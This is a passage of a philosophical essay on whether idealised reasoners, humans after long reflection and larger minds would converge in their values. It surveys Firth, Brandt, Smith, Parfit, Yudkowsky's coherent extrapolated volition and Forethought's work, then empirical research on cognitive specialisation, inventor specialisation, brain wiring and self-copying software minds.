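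On an idealising account, things are valuable because the idealised person wants them. An ideal astronomer, by contrast, predicts an eclipse correctly because of where the Moon will be. The idealised person has no similar independent fact about value to get right, so if idealised people agree, something else has to explain it, such as what they wanted at the start or how the philosopher chose to idealise them.

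### Observers and advisers

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines how the act affects everyone, is impartial and consistent, and has no passions directed at particular people, but is otherwise a normal human. Firth needs these observers to agree, because an act that only some of them approve of does not meet his definition. He makes agreement easier by removing their attachments to particular people. They would not favour one parent's daughter over another's, but this is because they lack such attachments, not because of what they know.

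Richard Brandt doubted that ideal observers would all react the same way. He had looked for evidence in the 1940s by studying the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. Hopi children played roughly with captured birds, which often died, and adults saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for factual beliefs that might explain why their attitude differed from his, such as a belief that birds feel no pain. He found none, and tentatively concluded that some moral disagreements would remain even if people agreed about the facts. Critics such as Michele Moody-Adams reply that an outsider can easily miss how people understand what they are doing, so Brandt could not be sure that he and the Hopi agreed about the facts.

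In 1979 Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings all the relevant information to mind. Someone who wants to be a professor only because their parents would be ashamed of any other career might lose that desire. The test can also remove desires that seem harmless. A person who vividly pictured every stage of digestion might stop wanting to eat with friends. Brandt did not require different people to end up with the same desires.

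In 1986, Peter Railton treated the idealised self as an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and would find milk hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Because the informed self considers what to want for the actual self in his actual situation, two people's advisers can recommend different things. For morality, Railton asked what it would be rational to approve if everyone's interests counted equally. As with Firth, this equal weighting produces much of the agreement.

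In 1989 David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to desire to desire if we imagined it as fully as possible. By this definition, all humans share the same values if they have the same dispositions. If their dispositions differ, something may be a value for one group and not for another. Lewis did not claim to know whether all humans have the same dispositions.

### Smith's argument for convergence

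Michael Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he made agreement part of what it means for anything to be desirable. As Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains, he wanted morality to be objective without assuming any properties beyond the natural world. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. If morality is objective, moral reasons cannot depend on what a particular person happens to want.
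2. So something is desirable only if everyone would want it once nobody could fault their beliefs or desires by reasoning.
3. People who reason well change their beliefs about what is desirable in response to arguments, and their desires change to match.
4. As the arguments improve, those beliefs come together, and so do the desires.

For Smith, the agreement has to include every possible rational being. He imagines that all actual people want only as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but only by accident, because there could have been people who wanted something else. The agreement he requires must come from reasoning itself, whatever people wanted to begin with.

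Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, works out what Smith's agreement would involve. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves count as agreeing, because both would describe their desire in the same words. By this measure Ana and Ben already agree, so even if Smith were right, fully rational people could still compete. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) examines whether Smith can consistently accept both convergence and the special reasons parents have, and proposes rethinking convergence to accommodate those reasons.

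Tastes are another difficulty, because nobody expects reason to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer, but agrees that if he preferred wine he would have a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel points out that this works only for some preferences, using a distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach and is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it, but opposes cruelty even in a situation where he would enjoy it. So Smith's rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ideals, such as always dressing fashionably, that people can hold without thinking anyone else should.

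Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped to settle disputes that once looked hopeless, such as the one over slavery. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came from factual errors, from religious authority, or from arguments addressed to people who were in no position to object. Many of the people who came to agree also shared a culture and a moral vocabulary. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. The world's values may not even be converging. Forethought cites a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, which found that Western countries and the rest of the world had moved further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

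Requiring everyone to agree also makes the theory fragile, because a single dissenter would break the agreement. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith has no adequate answer to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, who might reason perfectly well and still want to go on stealing. Sobel adds that if reasons required full convergence and people didn't converge, they would have no reason even to avoid pain, which he finds hard to take seriously.

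Smith now accepts that his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers all the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that he himself finds good. Shinger ends up wanting the greatest total welfare, and Shcanlon wants people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To show that ideal reasoners agree, Smith would have to say which of the two is not ideal. He can't pick the one who is wrong about what is desirable, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish what is desirable. In 1994 he blamed such failures on groupthink or arrogance, but he now admits that he could not identify either without assuming the right answer.

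He has since tried to derive morality from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, feeds well at its host's expense. A good agent, Smith argues, is very good at finding out about the world and satisfying its desires, and has those abilities securely. He thinks moral requirements on every reflective agent follow from this. In related work he argues that an ideal agent would want to protect these abilities in its own future self, and then in other people. The move to other people is the hard part, as it was in Petersen's argument about software that copies itself. A tyrant can guard his own abilities while destroying everyone else's, and he might not care if we told him that this made him a defective agent.

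### Coherent eccentrics

Philosophers have imagined people who seem to reason perfectly but want appalling or bizarre things. One is Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who posed a problem for Petersen's argument. He knows exactly what his victims feel, his desires never conflict, and more information would only make him better at torturing people.

Parfit imagined a man with "Future Tuesday Indifference", who doesn't mind pain that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs about time or Tuesdays. If Parfit was right to call him irrational, a person can know all the facts, be perfectly consistent and still want the wrong thing.

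Sharon Street defended these eccentrics in 2009, arguing that they seem less mistaken once we imagine them in enough detail. Much depends on what happens to Parfit's man when Tuesday arrives. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one possibility she considers, in which his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the operation he arranged. This conflict between his earlier and later selves could explain why he seems irrational. In another version, pain on a Tuesday never bothers him, even while it lasts. He then has nothing to regret, but he is so unlike us that we may wonder whether he feels what we call pain.

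Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, given what he values, though the rest of us would have every reason to stop him. She adds that no actual human is likely to be like this. Real people who are cruel usually want other things, such as friendship or respect, and on reflection those desires could give them reason to stop being cruel. Her defence therefore counts against Smith's view, which requires every possible rational being to agree, but it does not show that idealised humans would want different things.

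### Parfit's reply

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit predicted that nearly all actual people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He thought many present disagreements came from false beliefs, self-interest or borderline cases that may have no exact answer. He expected that nearly everyone would agree that suffering is bad. He admitted that lasting disagreement in ideal conditions would be a serious problem for his belief that there are moral truths.

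Parfit also thought it was too early to judge whether people would come to agree about morality. In 1984 he wrote that belief in God had held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics was very young. Sobel notes that this weakens one argument for convergence. If religion shaped most moral thinking until recently, past agreement is weak evidence of what people would believe without it.

Parfit's prediction has the same weakness as Smith's argument, which is that someone has to decide what counts as a distorting influence. A slave owner's income is a fairly clear case, because we can see how it would affect his judgement without first deciding whether slavery is wrong. But if we called any upbringing that leads people to disagree with us a distortion, the prediction would be true by definition. Parfit's prediction was also about people's moral beliefs. Caligula could believe that suffering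 is bad and still cause it, so agreement in moral beliefs guarantees that values converge only if people want what they believe to be good.

### Too much information

Sobel has also questioned whether full information is a clear idea. To compare all the lives you could lead, your idealised self would have to know what each is like from the inside. He argued in 1994 that there are lives you can't know this way while remembering the others. For example, a woman might live contentedly in a closed religious community, never having heard of the alternatives. Your idealised self has heard of all of them, so it can't experience her life as she does. It could live each life in turn and forget it before the next, but at the end it would have to recover thousands of incompatible outlooks at once. Nothing guarantees that it would then compare them fairly.

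Such a mind would also be very unlike yours. Humans can't hold all the facts in mind at once, so a fully informed version of you might need a brain of astronomical size. In a 2021 essay on idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain as large as a galaxy. This larger self urges him to build a world of intricate machines that compute something he lacks the concepts to understand. Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies. He can't tell whether his larger self has seen something wonderful or has just become alien to him.

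### Acting only where wishes agree

Yudkowsky designed his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, to need only partial agreement. An extremely capable AI would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky's idealised people are also closer to who they wish to be, which covers cases that better information alone might not. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would extrapolate a Fred whose hatred has faded and who is horrified by the plan, so killing Steve would not count as what Fred wants.

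Yudkowsky distinguishes three things that can go wrong when someone extrapolates a wish:

- **Spread** means that the result is unpredictable. Fred might end up wanting any of several things.
- **Muddle** means that the wish contradicts itself. Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** means how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might find a wish from his far future incomprehensible.

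The strength and clarity of people's preferences would matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that make no sense to us. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely.

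This makes the proposal much more modest than Smith's theory. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the proposal, suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they agreed about little else. Such an agreement could prevent a disaster without specifying what kind of world the AI should build. If the coherent Caligula existed, his wishes would be one set among billions.

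Yudkowsky offered coherent extrapolated volition as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. He warned in the same document that he might abandon the idea within a year. He also left open whether different reasonable starting procedures would lead to the same final one, or whether each would lead to a different one that was acceptable by its own standards.

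### Many ways to idealise one person

Carlsmith thinks this problem arises even for one person. Suppose reading a certain novel would turn you from an altruist into an egoist, although the novel contains no false statements or bad arguments. Full information seems to include having read it. Afterwards you would think the novel had enlightened you, but now you would probably call it brainwashing. If there were an independent truth about value, we could ask which reaction was right, but on an idealising account we have no such truth to appeal to until someone has chosen the idealising procedure.

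Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealisation procedure and finds problems with each. We could look for one that is best regardless of what anyone wants, but facts alone do not determine how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions. We could use the procedure you favour today, but you may be undecided, or you may favour one that protects your current opinions from any challenge. Or we could use the procedure your idealised self would choose, but this is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Many procedures would also pass that test, because a procedure that made you love paperclips could also make you grateful for the change.

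So a single person may have many idealised selves who want different things. For example, reflection might lead Rosa to any of the three rankings of fruit that would end her circular preferences. If one person's idealised selves disagree, we have less reason to expect those of different people to agree.

Carlsmith accepts that his possible selves might agree about a lot, and he doubts, for example, that any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. Idealisation may therefore be better for ruling out goals than for choosing one, which fits Yudkowsky's view that an AI should need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Beyond that, Carlsmith thinks people have to decide what to value, because no hypothetical self can settle it for them.

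### Agreement that would shape the future

In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power will come to agree about what makes the future good. They look for convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivating, meaning that most of these people would reach the right view and want to act on it. If reflection reliably had this effect, even a world dictator might create an excellent future. A surprising number of their early readers believed this.

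People will follow moral arguments wherever they lead only if they want to do whatever is best, much as Grace and Hugh want whatever is good for their daughter. Someone who just wants to help the poor would carry on doing so even after learning that something else was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people want to do whatever is best.

Today's agreement about goods such as health and wealth may not last either. The next table uses invented scores to show how the hedonist and the preference theorist could come to disagree.

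| Use of resources | Value to a hedonist | Value to a preference theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Cure common diseases | 10 | 10 |
| Create pure bliss with few desires left | 1,000 | 5 |
| Create people with many desires and satisfy them | 20 | 1,000 |

Once technology makes the last two options possible, each side's favourite seems almost worthless to the other, even though neither side has changed its mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two lists of priorities that start with the same entries but eventually diverge, so that following one rules out following the other.

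The split matters more if a future's value drops steeply as it departs from the ideal. If a mixed future scored 900 for both sides in the table, they would lose little by disagreeing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think, though, that on most views only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value.

### Reflection as a random walk

Forethought's comparison of reflection to a long walk has a mathematical version. Suppose each person's moral view is a point on a map, everyone starts at the same point, and reflection moves each view about at random. In this model, which Forethought sets out in a footnote, the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. Reflecting for 100 times as long leaves people 10 times as far apart. If random steps move a view with variance *σ*² per year in each direction, then after *t* years

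expected distance between two views = σ√(πt)

The result changes if something also pulls views towards one point, as good arguments for a true moral theory might. Suppose this pull closes a fraction *k* of the remaining distance each year. The expected distance between two views then stops growing and levels off at

σ√(π/2k)

The table compares the two cases, with σ set to 1 and a pull of 1% a year.

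| Years of reflection | Distance with no pull | Distance with a 1% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 11.7 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 12.5 |

The two cases are indistinguishable after one year but completely different after 10,000 years. We may therefore learn little about which case we are in from the small amount of moral reflection that humans have done so far. In the model, people reflect separately. If they exchanged arguments and their steps had a correlation of 0.99, the distance between them in the case with no pull would be only a tenth as large, but it would still grow without limit.

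Superintelligent advisers would let people reflect far more, and could remove factual errors and plain mistakes in reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help, but note that people would choose their own advisers. Politicians today mostly hire people who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Some people may also not want to follow their reflective selves at all. If you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that, after thousands of years of reflection, you would see no justification for favouring your partner over a stranger, you would probably buy the present anyway.

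### Would wealth make people act on their ideals?

People who agree about the good may still prefer to look after themselves. One hopeful argument is that self-interest runs out of things to buy. Suppose someone gets satisfaction of

100 ln x + y

from spending *x* on themselves and *y* on making the world better. The next unit spent on themselves is worth 100/*x* to them, which falls below 1 once *x* passes 100. If they have 1,000 to spend, they give away 90%. If they have a million, they give away 99.99%. Even a weak wish to do good would direct most of the spending in a very rich world.

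MacAskill and Moorhouse take this argument seriously but doubt that it settles the matter. Some selfish wishes may never run out, such as the wish for more years of bliss, more copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival. Today's billionaires also give away little. Their wealth of roughly $16 trillion would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Even when people do spend their wealth on ideals, the ideals may be mistaken.

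### A dilemma about moral truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that widespread, accurate and motivating convergence is unlikely whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, people may discover them and come to agree, but the truth would probably seem strange and might demand things that people don't want to do. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, people may avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, people may accept the truth and ignore it, as some agree that they ought to give but don't.

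This half of the argument shows that convergence could fail, but gives less reason to think it would. People can avoid an unwelcome truth only if they suspect what it is, and a child who grows up with it has no chance to avoid it. Ideas can also stop seeming strange. The claim that slavery is always wrong would have sounded bizarre in many past societies, but it now guides people's behaviour with little effort. Forethought accepts that if a strong form of moral realism is true, reflection might itself make people want to do what is best.

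If there are no independent moral truths, people might still define the good as what they would want after reflecting. Morality would then be closer to what each person already cares about, so people would be more easily motivated to act on it, but they would have less reason to agree with each other. They might still agree if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that anyone who doubts that there are objective moral truths should be just as suspicious of that idea.

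### Free parameters

The second half of the dilemma relies on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters", choices that neither facts nor logic seem to settle. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to create as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including experiences no human has had, and on what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People with other moral theories would also have to agree on how to trade happiness against knowledge or beauty, and on how quickly additional amounts of a good thing lose value. People's methods of reflection have free parameters too, such as how far they are willing to move from their first intuitions.

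Small chances of disagreement add up. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of *n* separate choices, the chance that they agree on all of them is

0.9ⁿ

With 10 choices this is about 35%, and with 50 it is about 0.5%. The calculation assumes the choices are independent, but people who agree about what happiness is might also tend to agree about which experiences are best. As with the split between hedonists and preference theorists, an imperfect match is a disaster only if small differences destroy most of the value.

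Someone who rejects moral realism could still hope that all minds will favour the experiences that attract them most strongly. Forethought replies that many people value experiences they are not drawn to, and value some that they would find unpleasant in another setting, such as the feelings that come with hard exercise or sad films.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same values. Exact agreement would have to come from something about the world, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or a quality in good experiences that makes anyone who has them recognise them as good. Either would probably influence other minds too, so they expect either very little convergence or convergence among many kinds of mind. This reasoning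 is convincing if agreement has to be exact, but if rough agreement is enough, shared biology could still give humans more in common with one another than with an AI.

### Wanting others to get what they want

Some readers replied that, after reflecting, they would want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. If everyone felt this way, people could support the same future without sharing a theory of the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse are doubtful, because reflection may change people beyond recognition. They compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

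How far this would bring people together also depends on how strong the wish is, and on how quickly people's own aims run out of uses for resources. Suppose Ana and Ben divide a fortune between their favourite projects. Each counts the success of the other's project as worth *w* times the success of their own. If success grows with the square root of the money spent, the share each wants for their own project is

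1/(1 + w²)

When *w* is 0.5, each wants 80% of the money for their own project, so they disagree badly. When *w* is 0.9, each wants about 55%, and they nearly agree. But if success grows in direct proportion to the money, each wants all of it even when *w* is 0.99, and only complete impartiality would remove the conflict. People also can't defer to one another completely, because if Ana and Ben each want only what the other wants, neither has an independent preference for the other to follow.

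People who never agree could still make a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that would be almost fully satisfied with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, and another that wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the first group keeps our galaxy and the second takes the rest, both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is a more realistic route to a very good future than convergence, but it could fail if a few people hold all the power or if some groups use threats to get their way. It also works best when the groups want different things, because two groups that each want every galaxy for their own god would have little to trade.

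## Do larger minds become more specialised and more varied?

Supporters of the growing variety position think that minds become more specialised as they get larger, and so less like one another. A larger mind, in this sense, is one that can learn, remember and think about more, whatever its physical size. The argument has four steps:

1. A larger mind has room for more interests.
2. It can go further into each of them, and so reach branches of a subject that a smaller mind never discovers.
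3. In those branches it finds more things to care about.
4. Two large minds therefore have more ways to differ than two small ones.

Knowledge gives minds more ways to differ. Someone who has never heard of lichens can't be fascinated by them, but a botanist can go on to study the lichens that grow on gravestones, and may become one of a handful of people who care about them. However, minds that have more ways to differ don't necessarily differ more, just as a huge space of possible minds doesn't show how varied the existing ones are.

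### Choosing from ten fields

A simple count shows when the argument could work. It is only an illustration, and says nothing about how any actual mind behaves. Suppose there are 10 fields of knowledge and every mind masters k of them. The number of possible profiles is

10! / (k! (10 − k)!)

If two minds each master k of 10 fields, chosen at random, the average number of fields that only one of them has mastered is 2k(10 − k)/10.

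| Fields each mind masters | Possible profiles | Fields that only one of two minds has mastered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 120 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 252 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 120 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Minds become more varied as their capacity grows, until they can master about half of what there is to know. Beyond that point variety falls, and minds that can master everything all know the same things.

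But the number of fields may not stay at 10. If learning creates new fields, and minds go from mastering 5 of 10 to mastering 10 of 20, the number of possible profiles rises from 252 to 184,756. Mathematics alone has infinitely many theorems, so no mind will ever know them all. Whether variety keeps growing depends on whether the number of things worth learning grows as fast as the capacity to learn them.

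Minds must also have some reason to choose differently. If everyone picks the five most useful fields, only one of the 252 profiles will exist. People might choose differently because they have different talents, or because crowded fields offer fewer rewards.

### Are abler people's talents more uneven?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called g, for general intelligence. In the 1920s Charles Spearman noticed that test scores were less closely related among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. The idea that abilities are less closely correlated at higher levels of ability became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

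If the law holds, abler people have more uneven profiles. When two tests have a correlation of r, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of

√(2(1 − r))

Suppose the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic scores were 0.6 among less able people and 0.4 among abler ones. If scores were standardised within each group, the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two scores would be 0.89 in the less able group and 1.10 in the abler one. Vocabulary would therefore be a poorer guide to arithmetic ability among abler people.

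Most of the evidence supports the law. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that tests correlate less with each other and with g as ability rises. A stricter review by Moritz Breit and colleagues, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), included only methodologically sound studies, 51 in all, with 264,300 participants. These studies mostly supported the law in both children and adults.

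Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from the start of kindergarten to the end of fifth grade. The children took up to seven rounds of tests in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and switching between rules. Leaving out the parts of the model that concern particular subjects, the predicted score on each test was

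a × g + b × g²

If b is negative, extra general ability adds less to the score of a child who already has a lot of it. For fourth-grade mathematics, a was 0.838 and b was −0.128. A small increase in g therefore raised the predicted score by 1.09 times that amount for a child one standard deviation below average, and by 0.58 times that amount for a child one standard deviation above. Of the 34 estimates of b, 26 were negative, two were positive and six were too close to zero for their sign to be clear.

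The effect is often smaller than this. The corresponding coefficient averaged −0.046 in *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, a meta-analysis of test results from 42,207 German children and adolescents. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) found the pattern at every age in 4,129 Germans, most strongly in young adults.

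Something other than ability could produce the same pattern. Capable children who are ill, bored or confused by the language will do badly on every test, and if some of the low scorers are such children, the tests will look more closely related at the bottom of the scale. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed with a simulation that such disturbances could be enough to produce the pattern. A test that is too easy for the ablest children would also make extra ability appear to add less. And the law doesn't show up clearly in every study. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at the ages of seven, nine and ten. The scores were slightly more correlated in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

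Bardach and colleagues found a second kind of specialisation, which matters more for the argument about larger minds. When the children started kindergarten, mathematical skill that was separate from g explained almost none of the variation in their mathematics scores. By fourth grade it explained about 17%. Most of the other tests showed the same pattern to varying degrees. These results fit a theory that children invest their general ability in whatever they study and enjoy, so their skills grow apart over time. This happened among children in general, so a mind doesn't need unusual ability to specialise, and may only need time.

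### Mathematicians and writers

Uneven talents make people's lives more varied only if people act on them. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, has followed several thousand talented Americans since they were about 12. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) examines the careers of 2,409 of its participants, all in the top 1% of ability for their age. Before they were 13, they had all taken the SAT, an exam American teenagers usually take when applying to university.

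Park measured each child's level of ability by adding their mathematical and verbal scores, and the tilt of that ability by subtracting the verbal score from the mathematical one. More than 25 years after the exam, he looked at what the children had achieved.

| Later achievement | Average mathematics score at 12 | Average verbal score at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 642 | 499 |
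| Doctorate in the humanities | 553 | 572 |
| Patent | 626 | 471 |
| Novel or other literary publication | 561 | 567 |

The inventors and the writers had similar total scores, and Park found no significant difference in level between people who succeeded in the sciences and those who succeeded in the humanities. But their tilts were very different, with a gap of 0.63 standard deviations between people with science and humanities doctorates, and 1.67 between people with patents and those with literary publications.

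At 12, the future writers scored about as well in mathematics as typical teenagers about to start university. Many of them could probably have had scientific careers, so it seems people's relative strengths influence what they do even when they could do several things well. The argument for growing variety depends on people making this sort of choice.

It is less clear that such choices become more varied as ability rises, because everyone in the study was highly able. Tilt might guide ordinary people's careers just as much. Park also left out several fields that lie between the extremes, including biology and the social sciences. Boys tilted towards mathematics 0.72 standard deviations more than girls did and went on to earn most of the patents, so some of the apparent effect of tilt may come from other differences between men's and women's careers.

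According to *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, tilt is unrelated to general ability. This concerns only the average direction of tilt, so it doesn't rule out that abler people are more specialised. Suppose half of a very able group leaned heavily towards mathematics and half towards words. Their average tilt would be zero, the same as in a group where everyone was equally good at both.

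### More to learn than one person can

Whole professions can also become more specialised without anyone's brain getting bigger. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) argues that this has happened to inventors. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate, but the amount they must learn before they can invent anything new keeps growing. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field.

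Jones looked for both responses in American patents:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999.
- Among people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- The probability that someone inventing alone switched to a different technical field for their next patent fell by about 6% per decade. This figure covers only inventors who applied for another patent within three years.

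The invention of the microprocessor shows why narrower experts need teams. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones also compared fields, judging how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this number was larger, teams were bigger and lone inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents, for example, had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Surprisingly, people made their first invention at about 29 in almost every field, however much there was to learn.

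His model offers an explanation. The cost of an inventor's education is

(breadth × depth)^ε

where depth is how much there is to know about each part of a field, breadth is how much of the field the inventor covers, and ε is a positive number. If drug research took many more years of study than toy design but paid no better, fewer people would choose it. People go on switching careers until the rewards even out, and by then inventors in all fields are willing to spend about the same on education. Breadth × depth must then be the same everywhere, so an inventor in a field that is twice as deep covers half as much of it.

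In the model, even inventors with identical talents and tastes would do better by learning different things. When many inventors know the same things, they duplicate one another's work, so each has fewer new ideas. This advantage disappears for minds that have no contact with each other. Two isolated civilisations might study exactly the same subjects, since neither would lose anything when the other made the same discovery.

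Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. People might also switch fields less because companies give them narrower jobs. But if his explanation is right, inventors became more specialised because the stock of knowledge grew while their own capacity stayed much the same. In the ten-field example, this is like keeping k at 5 while the number of fields rises to 20 or 30. A mind whose capacity grew faster than knowledge would then have less need to specialise.

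### Wiring in larger brains

There is also a biological reason to think that size itself leads to specialisation. Ringo (1991), in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, concluded that each cell in a larger brain has to connect to a smaller share of the others, and that larger brains may therefore be more specialised. If a brain has 1,000 cells and each sends signals directly to a tenth of them, it needs 100,000 connections. A brain with 10,000 cells connected in the same proportion needs 10 million, which is a hundred times as many connections for ten times as many cells. Those connections must also be longer, which makes communication slower.

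Delays matter most for tasks that need many exchanges between distant regions. *Time is of the essence* (1994) estimates that a signal takes over 25 milliseconds to travel along a fibre of average size between the temporal lobes, which are on opposite sides of the human brain. Four round trips would take at least 200 milliseconds. Doing such work entirely on one side is faster, which could explain why the left and right halves of the brain have different specialities. If so, elephants and whales should have especially specialised halves.

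Several studies of brain scans fit this account:

- In a comparison of 14 primate species, *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain* found that larger brains were less connected overall, and that the wiring of their left and right halves differed more.
- *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* found that larger brains had more clearly separated modules, which are groups of closely connected regions.
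- Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, found that people with larger brains had stronger connections within each half, but hardly any more between the halves.

However, *Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class* (2020) found that overall connectivity was similar across 123 species. Species with fewer connections between the two halves of the brain made up for it with better connections within each half. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that as the cortex gains cells, the volume of wiring grows much faster in rodents than in primates. So larger brains do seem to face a wiring problem, but size alone doesn't determine how they deal with it.

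Dividing a brain into specialised areas does not make it more intelligent either. A cow's brain is over a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but a cow is no cleverer. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that larger brains have more specialised areas because they cannot keep all their cells well connected, not because they are smarter. The same article describes a study in which people whose brain areas communicated by more direct routes tended to have higher IQs, which suggests that good connections between distant areas help people think.

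Ringo's argument is about parts of one brain, so it also doesn't show that larger minds differ more from one another. Nearly all humans have separate areas for recognising faces and for understanding speech, and having these areas in common makes us alike. Similarly, two large companies that each have a legal department, a finance department and a canteen may be more alike than two market stalls. Specialisation inside a mind can even make that mind more of a generalist, because different parts can become good at different things.

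### Minds that can copy themselves

Humans specialise because they have short lives, learn slowly and can't hand their knowledge directly to anyone else. A mind made of software might escape all three limits. Whether it would still specialise depends on how well it could share what it learned.

Suppose each of the ten fields takes five years to master. A person with 25 years for study can master five of them. A software mind could make ten copies of itself and have each study a different field. After five years, the copies would have mastered all ten fields between them. If they could then merge their memories, each copy would have mastered every field, and they would all have the same profile. Otherwise they would be ten different specialists, although they began as the same mind. Copying would therefore make minds more specialised unless the copies could merge their memories.

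Shared memory would remove much of the burden that Jones describes, because only one copy would have to learn each thing, but it would leave the delays that Ringo and others think shaped the brain. Even light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, more than twice the delay between the two sides of a human brain. A mind spread across the planet would therefore do its fastest thinking locally. With enough storage, each place could still keep a full copy of everything the mind knew, so the places might do different work without having different knowledge. Keeping those copies the same would be harder over longer distances. Parts of a mind four light years apart would learn of each other's discoveries at least four years late, and might study different questions as a result.

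Specialisation thus results from limits on time, memory and communication. Size matters mainly because it can tighten some of these limits, as it does for wiring, and loosen others, as when a larger memory lets a mind master more fields.

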